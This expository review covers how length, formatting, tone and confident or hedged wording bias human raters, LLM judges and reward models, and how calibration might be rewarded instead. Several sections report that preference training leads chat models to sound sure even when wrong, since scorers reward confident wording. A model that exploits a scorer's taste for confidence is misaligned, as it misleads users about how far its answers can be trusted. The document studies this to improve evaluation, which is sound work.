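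Ordinary comparisons leave the effect of length unclear, even with careful annotators. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people chose the output built to be better 66.9% of the time, but those outputs were also longer, and about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If length itself caused all of that share, removing its effect would lower the win rate to about 56%. The paper doesn't conclude that it did, because better outputs may need to be longer.

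Tone is easier to vary without changing length much. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote replies to people who asked whether they were in the wrong, making the replies more receptive to the asker. For the human-written replies, a separate check compared the conclusions before and after the rewrite. Participants preferred the receptive versions of these replies by an average of 1.00 on the study's scale, and by 0.99 after a regression controlled for the difference in word count, so extra words don't explain the preference.

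Among participants who thought the asker was in the wrong, the receptive rewrite gained 1.17 when the original came from a person and 0.28 when it came from a language model, probably because the model's replies already sounded receptive. A tester who starts from a chatbot's answers may therefore find that making them more polished or friendly has only a small effect, and that removing those qualities has a larger one.

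### LLM judges

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compares an LLM judge's reactions to style changes with its reaction to a factual error. The researchers used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They took the answers from the highest-scoring Llama-3-8B fine-tune they tested. To test a style change, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite all the answers in that style without changing or removing any factual claim, and the judge scored the new set against the same baseline. To test a factual error, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand.

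The benchmark score fell by 96% when the answers were sarcastic, 63% when they were as concise as possible, 13% when they contained the false fact, and 8% when they were repetitive and bland. The judge for this experiment was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

GPT-4o-mini's rewriting habits can't account for most of the loss, because it also rewrote the bland answers, and those lost only 8%. The comparison between sarcasm and errors is less fair than it looks. The prompt asked for an "obnoxious and irritating" tone, which many users would also reject, and one changed fact in a long answer may matter a great deal or very little, depending on the question. The 63% loss for conciseness is better evidence, provided that the compressed answers kept every claim and enough explanation to follow them.

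Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to score style, completeness, conciseness, safety and correctness separately before giving an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, a model's overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with its style score, 0.881 with its correctness score and 0.114 with its conciseness score. A judge that liked an answer overall may have given it a high style score for that reason, so the correlation doesn't show that style determined the verdict.

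Their other evidence comes from benchmarks with known answers. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena ratings, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, whose answers are mostly checkable. The weaker correlations could also arise because the two types of benchmark test different abilities, so the rewriting experiment is better evidence about style. The researchers also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, to give developers a score that doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

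SciStyleBench applies a similar test to research proposals. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and uses DeepSeek-V3 to write 15 variants of each. Some variants keep the substance and change the wording, for example by making the text more verbose, adding a grand vision, sounding more certain or stressing novelty. Others change the substance by removing the support for the idea, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful detail. A few combine the two, such as a flawed idea in confident wording. Six judges scored the variants with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for that idea.

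Their style bias index takes the score J of a variant relative to a plain version, subtracts the score of a paraphrase relative to the same plain version, and averages the size of the result. The plain version's score cancels, leaving

average of |J(variant) − J(paraphrase)|

The index therefore compares one rewrite with another, much as RATE does. It ignores the sign of each difference, so it doesn't show whether a style gained or lost points, and random variation in a judge's scores also raises it.

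For four general-purpose judges, the index averaged 0.566 points over the three settings. It was highest for clarity (1.185), where some effect of wording is reasonable, and second highest for feasibility (0.702), where an effect is harder to defend. The judges gave the version with better substance a higher score in 50.4% of cases. When a strong idea in plain wording was compared with a weak one in persuasive wording, the strong idea scored higher 55.4% of the time. Both figures count equal scores as failures, so a judge that often gives equal scores does badly. This may partly explain why the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 recognised better substance more often than the 27-billion-parameter version (86% against 51% without background papers).

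A test of style also needs some changes of substance, because a judge can show little style bias when its scores barely respond to anything. This was the case for OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers. Its style bias index was only 0.078 when it saw papers from the same field, but in every comparison it failed to give the better idea a higher score.

When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas, rewriting their style replaced an average of 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty. Telling the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring did not lower the index, which went from 0.566 to 0.581. The researchers also trained a small model to detect a text's style and warn the judge about it. This lowered the index only to 0.501, but the judges then preferred the strong plain idea to the weak persuasive one 89.9% of the time.

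Two annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 93% kept the scientific substance. The share was 97.5% for paraphrases and 87.5% for the variant that combined a grand vision, novelty and practical promise. At least some of the reaction to that variant was therefore to changed content.

### Reward models

RM-Bench varies both style and correctness. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the right and the wrong answers, so that a reward model could not simply pick the stronger chatbot's answer. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety prompts, the right answer is either a refusal or a helpful reply to a harmless question that sounds alarming.

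Every answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o removed the markdown from the detailed answer to make a plain one, then summarised the plain one to make a concise one. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the styles match, in three the right answer has the richer style, and in three the wrong answer does. Averaging accuracy over each group gives the three figures below, where guessing would score 50%.

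| Reward model | Right answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
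| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The top three rows are from the original 2024 test. The rest come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and Wang and colleagues include them in a comparison published in 2026.

The difference between the first and last columns measures how much style affects the model's judgments. It is 42 points for the 2024 Skywork model, which had the highest overall accuracy in the original test, and 4 points for its best successor. SOLAR, a chat model that the test used as a scorer, instead does worse when the right answer has the richer style. A tester who looked only at the last column would rank SOLAR first among the 2024 models and miss that it favours plain answers.

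The successors don't all share the improvement. The two 8-billion-parameter V2 models were trained with the same pipeline but started from different language models, and they are 16 points apart in the last column. A model that does well on this test may also still be affected by length elsewhere. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was one of the five models in which Fein and colleagues still found an effect of length on school maths problems.

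In RM-Bench, the average correct answer to a general question has 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 with markdown, while on code the averages are 503 and 664. A concise answer to a general question is a summary that leaves out most of the original, so part of a reward model's preference for the detailed version may be a preference for information. The model should still choose a short correct answer over a long incorrect one. RM-Bench has the advantage that correctness is known for every pair, unlike tests that record only which version a judge prefers.

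Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how chat models perform after training, using four reward models trained on different datasets and the chat models optimised against each. Chat models' benchmark scores fell less under style control when their reward models had done better on general questions where the wrong answer had the richer style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the chat models' performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older test of reward models. With only four reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

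### The same pairs for all three kinds of judge

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same content-fixed pairs to people, reward models and LLM judges. For each of five features, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer each one, and used the double rewrite to make one version with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions were about research in language processing, and paid annotators judged the rest. The four reward models were from 2024, and the LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

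| Version with more of the feature | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less often than by people |
| Vague, broad claims | much less often than by reward models | about 61% |

The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the version that agreed with the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Reward models did not show this excessive preference for agreement, so a team that replaces a reward model with an LLM judge may swap one bias for another.

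The reward models' preference for length was modest, which fits the small effects that Reber and colleagues measured. Human annotators preferred the shorter version, even though the longer one could contain extra facts. Longer answers tend to win arena votes, but they probably contain more information, whereas padding a finished answer mostly wastes the reader's time. The annotators also had to justify each choice in writing and may have read more closely than casual arena voters.

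People agreed poorly about individual pairs. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people picking at random between two answers would average 75%, or less if they sometimes picked a tie. The actual averages were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for agreement with the user and 80.7% for lists. The paper reports that models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but on length much of that disagreement may be noise in the human votes. The overall rates in the table are more reliable, though with about 90 usable pairs per feature, each human rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

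Ordinary preference data can be misleading about how much people like jargon. In the data that trained these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. In pairs with the same content, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. The annotators and questions were different, but a likely reason for the gap is that answers with technical terms in the training data were often better in other ways. The reward models learned to value the terms themselves more than people do.

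In the training data, annotators chose an answer with a list over one without it 65.5% of the time. When the two answers had the same content, people chose the list about 90% of the time, and reward models made almost the same choices. Removing the models' preference for lists would therefore move them away from what these readers wanted, at least for short questions in English.

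## Confident tone and perceived correctness

Confident wording, unlike a bullet list, implies something about how likely an answer is to be correct. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain" give the same date but imply different chances that it is right, and those implied chances can themselves be accurate or inaccurate. Expressed confidence is therefore partly style and partly substance, so two answers that differ only in confidence do not have exactly the same content.

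Confident tone should be judged by its calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Answers marked "90% sure" should be right nine times out of ten, and answers that open with "I'm not sure" should be wrong more often than answers that open with "I'm certain". Judges can reward this match when they know whether an answer is right. Otherwise they have little besides tone to judge by, and tend to treat confidence as evidence of correctness.

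### When confidence is good evidence

Psychologists call the habit of trusting confident speakers the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) defines it in two parts: people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and listeners who share their interests find confident statements more persuasive. When both parts hold, someone who can't check a claim does well to follow the more confident speaker.

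In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students looked at the same nine photographs and tried to agree on which one showed a suspect. On most trials, one partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and neither could see the other's likeness. Each partner earned 40p if both chose the suspect, 20p if both chose the same wrong person, and nothing if they disagreed. In a pilot study, people who chose alone using the poor likeness picked the suspect 7% of the time. In the experiment, students with the poor likeness picked the suspect 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

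The students also described their pictures to each other, so the descriptions could have persuaded them as well as the tone. A second experiment used simple shapes, which left less to describe. The better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%. Effects were similar in a third experiment, where partners could only send instant messages, which suggests that wording can convey confidence without vocal or facial cues.

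Judging correctness by confidence fails when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. Few buyers are persuaded by a used-car dealer's assurance that a car will last, because dealers sound sure whatever the car's condition. A policy in training is in some ways like the dealer. If confident wording scores well even on wrong answers, training pushes the policy to sound sure whether or not it is right.

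People are more influenced by a speaker's confidence when they are unsure themselves. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, had 416 people in the United States estimate either the number of animals in a picture or a state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants then saw another person's estimate and confidence and could revise their own. In the picture task, a confident peer moved unsure participants an extra 12% of the way towards the peer's estimate, compared with an unconfident peer. Participants who were confident themselves moved an extra 5%. The corresponding figures in the election task were 8% and 5%. Raters who know least about a question are therefore probably the most likely to be swayed by a confident wrong answer.

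People do correct for misplaced confidence once they have evidence of it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it than when the witness had been unsure. But this correction takes attention. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who each got one fact right and one wrong. One sounded confident both times, and the other only when she was right. Adults later believed the second witness, but adults doing another task at the same time believed the one who always sounded confident, as did children of five and six.

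Raters have little chance to make this correction in a preference judgment. An arena voter usually has no record of either model's earlier mistakes. Paid annotators may work through many pairs quickly, which makes them less likely to notice when a response's confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

### How tone changes the errors people see

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They added a hidden instruction to each prompt, telling the chat model to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. One group of crowd workers scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each kind of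 error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The instructions changed more than the tone, so it is important to compare both groups' marks on the same answers. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model told to be cautious explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, so the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, but the crowd workers found more.

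The researchers may have been somewhat biased in their marking, since they knew what they were testing. Errors may also be harder to spot in assertive answers. Even so, a cautious tone seems to have made crowd workers suspect errors that weren't there.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that accuracy affects overall scores only weakly. They used error marks from one group of annotators to predict quality scores from another, and factual errors lowered the predicted scores much less than refusals to answer did.

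Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. Participants saw a question and a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants did not see.

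The main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' default text conveyed little of their internal information about which answers were doubtful.

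In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants gave the highest estimates after reading "I am sure", lower ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest after "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised the estimates but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

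Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and people who trusted the answers looked badly overconfident. Current models would get more of these questions right, so the same level of trust would be more accurate on average, but people would probably still struggle to spot the remaining errors.

In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI adviser's level of certainty accounted for more of the variation in people's confidence in their own decisions (effect size 0.12) than the correctness of its advice did (0.03). Both effects were small, at less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

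### Plain statements count as confident

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that plainly worded answers can sound nearly as sure as emphatic ones. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic and nearly as often when it was plain, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

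Most chatbot answers come across as confident by default. Zhou and colleagues gave nine chat models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without asking about certainty, and only 5% of the answers contained any wording about it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also notes that default answers lacked words such as "might" and "possibly".

Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with the agent and see after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, participants chose correctly 97% of the time. For another group, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated afterwards. That group chose correctly only 86% of the time in the later rounds. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead, and chose correctly 98% of the time in the later rounds. The confident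 errors did more lasting harm, probably because participants could no longer tell which confident answers to trust. All the participants were in the United States, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports over-reliance in other languages too.

### Hedged answers in reward models

Zhou and colleagues also gave the opening phrases to a public reward model built on DeBERTa, one of the five that Fein and colleagues later tested. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Because the phrases contained no answer, these differences show how strongly the model reacts to wording rather than accuracy, though the rest of a real answer would also affect its score.

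Part of this penalty is reasonable, since a correct answer is more useful when the reader doesn't have to check it. According to Fein and colleagues, a reward model that can do the task should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest. They tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to maths and knowledge questions.

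All five reward models broke the order by scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, so they rewarded confidence where it does the most harm. Their accuracy at choosing the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. Four of the five models were close to the best available, so the problem is not limited to the older DeBERTa model.

### Hedged answers and LLM judges

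*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested LLM judges in two ways. In the first test, a judge marked a candidate answer right or wrong, given the question and a reference answer. In the second, it chose between a right and a wrong answer without a reference. GPT-4o added common hedges or emphatic phrases to the candidate answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. The table shows how often each judge was correct. Its first two columns cover right answers originally written by GPT-4.

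| Judge | Accepts a plain right answer | Accepts a hedged right answer | Picks the right answer, both plain | Picks the right answer when only it is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

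Larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o still rejected many hedged correct answers even when given the reference answer. Part of the reason may be that some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", could reasonably lead a strict grader to treat the response as not answering. Hedging also raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B rejected GPT-4's wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%. It seems to have treated a hedge as a sign of error whether or not the answer was wrong.

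Emphatic phrases also made the judges less likely to choose right answers in the second test, though hedges had a larger effect. When the right answer was emphatic and the wrong one was plain, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.9%. The judges therefore ranked plain wording first, emphatic second and hedged last, as the DeBERTa reward model did.

A penalty of this size can reverse a comparison between chat models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%. That is a loss of about 270 Elo points with no other change to the answers. The test probably overstates the loss for a well-calibrated model, which would hedge only its doubtful answers.

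More recent work finds the effect in other settings. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave confidently worded job interview answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model tested favoured the confident answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and found that the size of the effect depends on the judging procedure. With an ordinary prompt, the added assertiveness shifted the probability of the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 2 points or less with the best of the three procedures and 8 to 14 with the worst.

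### What training does to hedging

Suppose a policy has probability p of being right about a question and can answer plainly or with a hedge. If the scorer gives 4.03 to plain wording and −1.86 to hedged wording, whether or not the answer is correct, the plain answer scores 5.89 points higher at every value of p. The policy learns to answer plainly even when it is almost certainly wrong.

The outcome changes if the scores follow the order that Fein and colleagues describe. Take 3 for a plain right answer, 2 for a hedged right answer, 0 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a plain wrong answer. The expected scores are then

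plain: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

hedged: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

A plain answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above two-thirds, so the policy gains by hedging below that. In general, if a hedge loses c points on a right answer and saves s points on a wrong one, hedging raises the expected score when p is below s/(c + s). A developer can raise the threshold for medical questions by increasing the penalty for wrong answers given without a hedge. But the scheme only works if the scorer can tell often enough whether the answer is right.

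Real training seems to have followed the first pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after training on human preferences. The base models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the preference-trained versions did the opposite. In the GPT-3 family, a model trained only on example answers also favoured hedges, which suggests that preference training caused the change, although the models may differ in other ways.

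Zhou and colleagues looked for the source in four preference datasets behind the DeBERTa reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators did not favour emphasis. They mildly disfavoured hedges, perhaps because hedged answers were wrong more often, but the data doesn't record correctness. A reward model trained on such choices could still learn to penalise the hedge itself.

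Hosking and colleagues give preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on preferences may make models sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained this way, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned more mildly using preference scores, but the models differ in many other ways. Training that targets another style feature can also make answers more confident, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length.

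Police line-ups show how feedback can break the link between a person's confidence and accuracy. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* reports that a witness's confidence predicts accuracy fairly well under ideal conditions. But Wixted and Wells (2017) describe officers telling a hesitant witness that the choice was clearly right, after which the witness sounds more confident the next time. At trial, the jury hears an honest, confident witness who may have picked the wrong person. Preference training can have a similar effect on a chat model when it rewards confident answers that nobody has checked.

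### Letting the judge check

The most direct remedy is to let the judge check whether the answer is right, which seems to work for people. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, nine annotators marked answers to 100 questions using reference answers. They judged correctly 87.3% of the time for both plain and emphatic answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. However, the questions were factual and had short answers, which were easy to compare with the reference. A request for advice or an essay rarely has a single reference answer.

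A reference helped LLM judges less, as the first test in the table shows. Changing their prompts made the judges more robust but didn't remove the effect. The job interview study tested three methods for reducing the bias, also with limited success. Each narrowed the gap between confident and hedged answers for some models, but some models kept their bias or became more biased.

Tools let a judge gather its own evidence, for example by running code or querying a database, but they don't fully protect it from confident claims by others. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge checking whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When it also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but gave 0.70 and failed the agent.

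### Rewarding calibration

A developer can also score the match between confidence and accuracy directly, using questions with known answers. A standard measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − accuracy in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model marks 60 answers "90% sure" and gets 54 right, and marks another 40 "60% sure" and gets 12 right. The first group adds nothing to the error, and the second adds 40/100 × |0.6 − 0.3| = 0.12.

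Most answers don't state their confidence as a percentage, so the tester needs to convert their wording into a number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate the assertiveness of each statement from 0 to 1, and checks these ratings against human ratings. For instance, "almost certain" should score above "very good chance".

Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much calibrated wording would help readers. From their second experiment, they kept only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. People's estimates were better calibrated in these cases than with the default explanations, and people told right from wrong answers more reliably. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because most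 of them couldn't answer without the model. Readers can still use a truthful hedge to decide when to check elsewhere.

The wording of a hedge also affects how people receive it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events. Participants rated advisers lower when they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, they did mind a "probably" attached to otherwise confident advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that a forecast with a confidence interval was at least as persuasive as one without it in all but one of their studies. A chat model might therefore lose fewer votes with "about 70% likely" than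 with "I'm not sure". People may be less tolerant on factual questions, where they expect the adviser to know the answer.

A model can be well calibrated on average without showing readers which answers to check. If it is right 75% of the time, it could mark every answer "75% sure" and have no calibration error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence signals typically separate right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its correct answers. Hedging the doubtful answers instead loses less information, because readers still see them.

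Hedging can help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but the benefit depends on where the hedges appear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI worker's messages about placing puzzle pieces. Hedged messages lowered the worker's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100. People accepted slightly fewer of its correct moves (73.7%, compared with 79.0%) but were better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. When a threshold on the model's own uncertainty decided where to hedge, people accepted only 60.1% of the correct moves and did not show a similar improvement in telling them from wrong ones.

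### How much of the confidence effect to remove

Pairs with the same question and answer, one hedged and one direct, offer a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions, then removed that component before the model computed its score.

All five reward models then penalised hedging less. They more often chose hedged right answers over wrong ones, but also more often scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one. Each model still scored the direct version above the hedged one on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and scored the hedged version higher on questions it had got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

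Making the score ignore confidence altogether would go too far, because confident wording carries some information about accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues prompted their nine chat models to express certainty, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, on questions where guessing would give 25%. A score that ignored confidence would also stop rewarding good calibration, since a policy that hedged its wrong answers would score no better than one that hedged its right ones.

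Fein and colleagues measured this loss in a second test. They attached the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They then calculated the correlation between that label and whether the model could identify the right answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model always favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer. The columns show the correlation as the researchers removed more of the component associated with the confidence labels.

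| Reward model | No removal | Half | Full | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose preference for high confidence was mostly a bias. It cut the correlation by more than half for both Llama-based models, which were better calibrated at the start, but half-strength removal kept or improved it for these two. DeBERTa had almost no link between confidence and correctness before removal, so removal made little difference. Because a setting that improves one reward model can erase most of the useful signal in another, developers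 need questions with known answers to choose the strength for each model.

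## Deciding which presentation features should count

Comparing answers that have the same content but different presentation shows how much a presentation feature affects people's choices. Whoever runs a leaderboard or trains a reward model still has to decide whether that feature should affect the score. Some training methods treat length and formatting as pure error and remove their effect. The opposing view is that people value good presentation, so a measure of how much they like an answer should include it.

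### The case for counting presentation

Presentation affects how useful an answer is. Someone descaling a kettle gets more from six numbered steps than from the same six steps in a paragraph. A score that holds style equal gives a model no credit for numbering steps when that helps the reader.

Taste deserves some weight too. Readers who enjoy a friendly tone aren't making a mistake, and an analyst who removes the effect of tone from their judgments replaces their taste with the analyst's own. The analyst can't score a neutral version of the answer instead, because every answer has some length, layout and tone.

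These arguments assume that a vote shows what the voter wanted, which isn't always true. Someone who picks the long, wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat probably thinks it is right, not that headings matter more than physics. Their vote goes against the wish for accuracy that people expressed in the survey by Chen and colleagues.

Presentation should count when it helps readers understand or act, or when they enjoy it for its own sake, but not when it misleads them about the substance. The same feature can have any of these effects, so developers have to test how it affects readers. Bold type on the maximum dose of a medicine helps the reader, bold type on a few key nouns may only look pleasant, and bold step headings over a wrong calculation make it look more careful than it is.

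### Comprehension and task success

Education researchers use the word "signals" for headings, bold type, arrows, colour and other cues that direct a learner's attention to the important parts of a text or picture. Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey's 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies of signals found that headings and emphasis improved learning. Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German summary of the analysis for teachers, gives a plausible reason. Pupils often have to pick out the most relevant points from a mass of information, and highlighting helps them do this.

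The gain may be modest. For signals that link a text to its pictures, Richter (2019), in *Code for meta-analysis*, reports a correlation of 0.17 between having the signals and scores on tests of comprehension and transfer (applying what one has learned to new problems). If the groups were of equal size, a reader with the signals would outscore a reader without them about 60% of the time. The evidence was strongest for learners who knew little about the subject. Alpizar, Adesope and Wong (2020), in *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments*, cite some studies that found no improvement.

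A chatbot's formatting may help less than a textbook's. Designers of learning materials know which points matter and mark those, while a policy that learned to use bold type from votes may mark whatever makes the answer look organised. Students also expect a test afterwards, but many chatbot users want one fact or a quick recommendation. But someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject resembles the beginners who gained most from signals.

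A developer can measure the benefit directly by showing each reader one version of a content-fixed pair, chosen at random, and having them answer questions about the text or carry out the task it describes. They then compare how many readers succeed with each version and how long they take. If headings helped chatbot users as much as Richter's signals helped learners, about 130 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

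Asking readers how well they understood is a poor substitute, since longer explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

If readers do better with headings, the developer has a good reason not to adjust for headings in style control. The same experiment can separate needed explanation from padding, because extra steps that let more readers complete a task are part of the substance. It should test several amounts of a feature. Three headings may help the reader of a long answer, while fifteen in a short one probably get in the way, but a regression that only counts headings would treat every added heading alike.

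### Choices that last

Warmth, humour, emoji and formality are matters of taste that mostly don't affect whether a reader can follow an answer. But a first reaction to them may not last, since a joke that amuses someone once may annoy them the tenth time. One reasonable approach is to count these preferences only if people make the same choice after they have had time to reflect.

In this test, readers choose between two versions of an answer. Some days later, they see the same pair in the opposite order, with a note that both versions contain the same information. Ideally, they spend the days in between using a chatbot that writes in the style they chose.

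Repeating the choice also helps distinguish indifferent readers from readers with opposed tastes, which a win rate alone can't do. If emoji win 50% of votes, every reader might be indifferent, or half might love emoji and half hate them. Indifferent readers who pick at random would repeat their first choice about half the time, while readers with firm tastes would nearly always repeat it. If tastes are firm but opposed, no single default will suit everyone.

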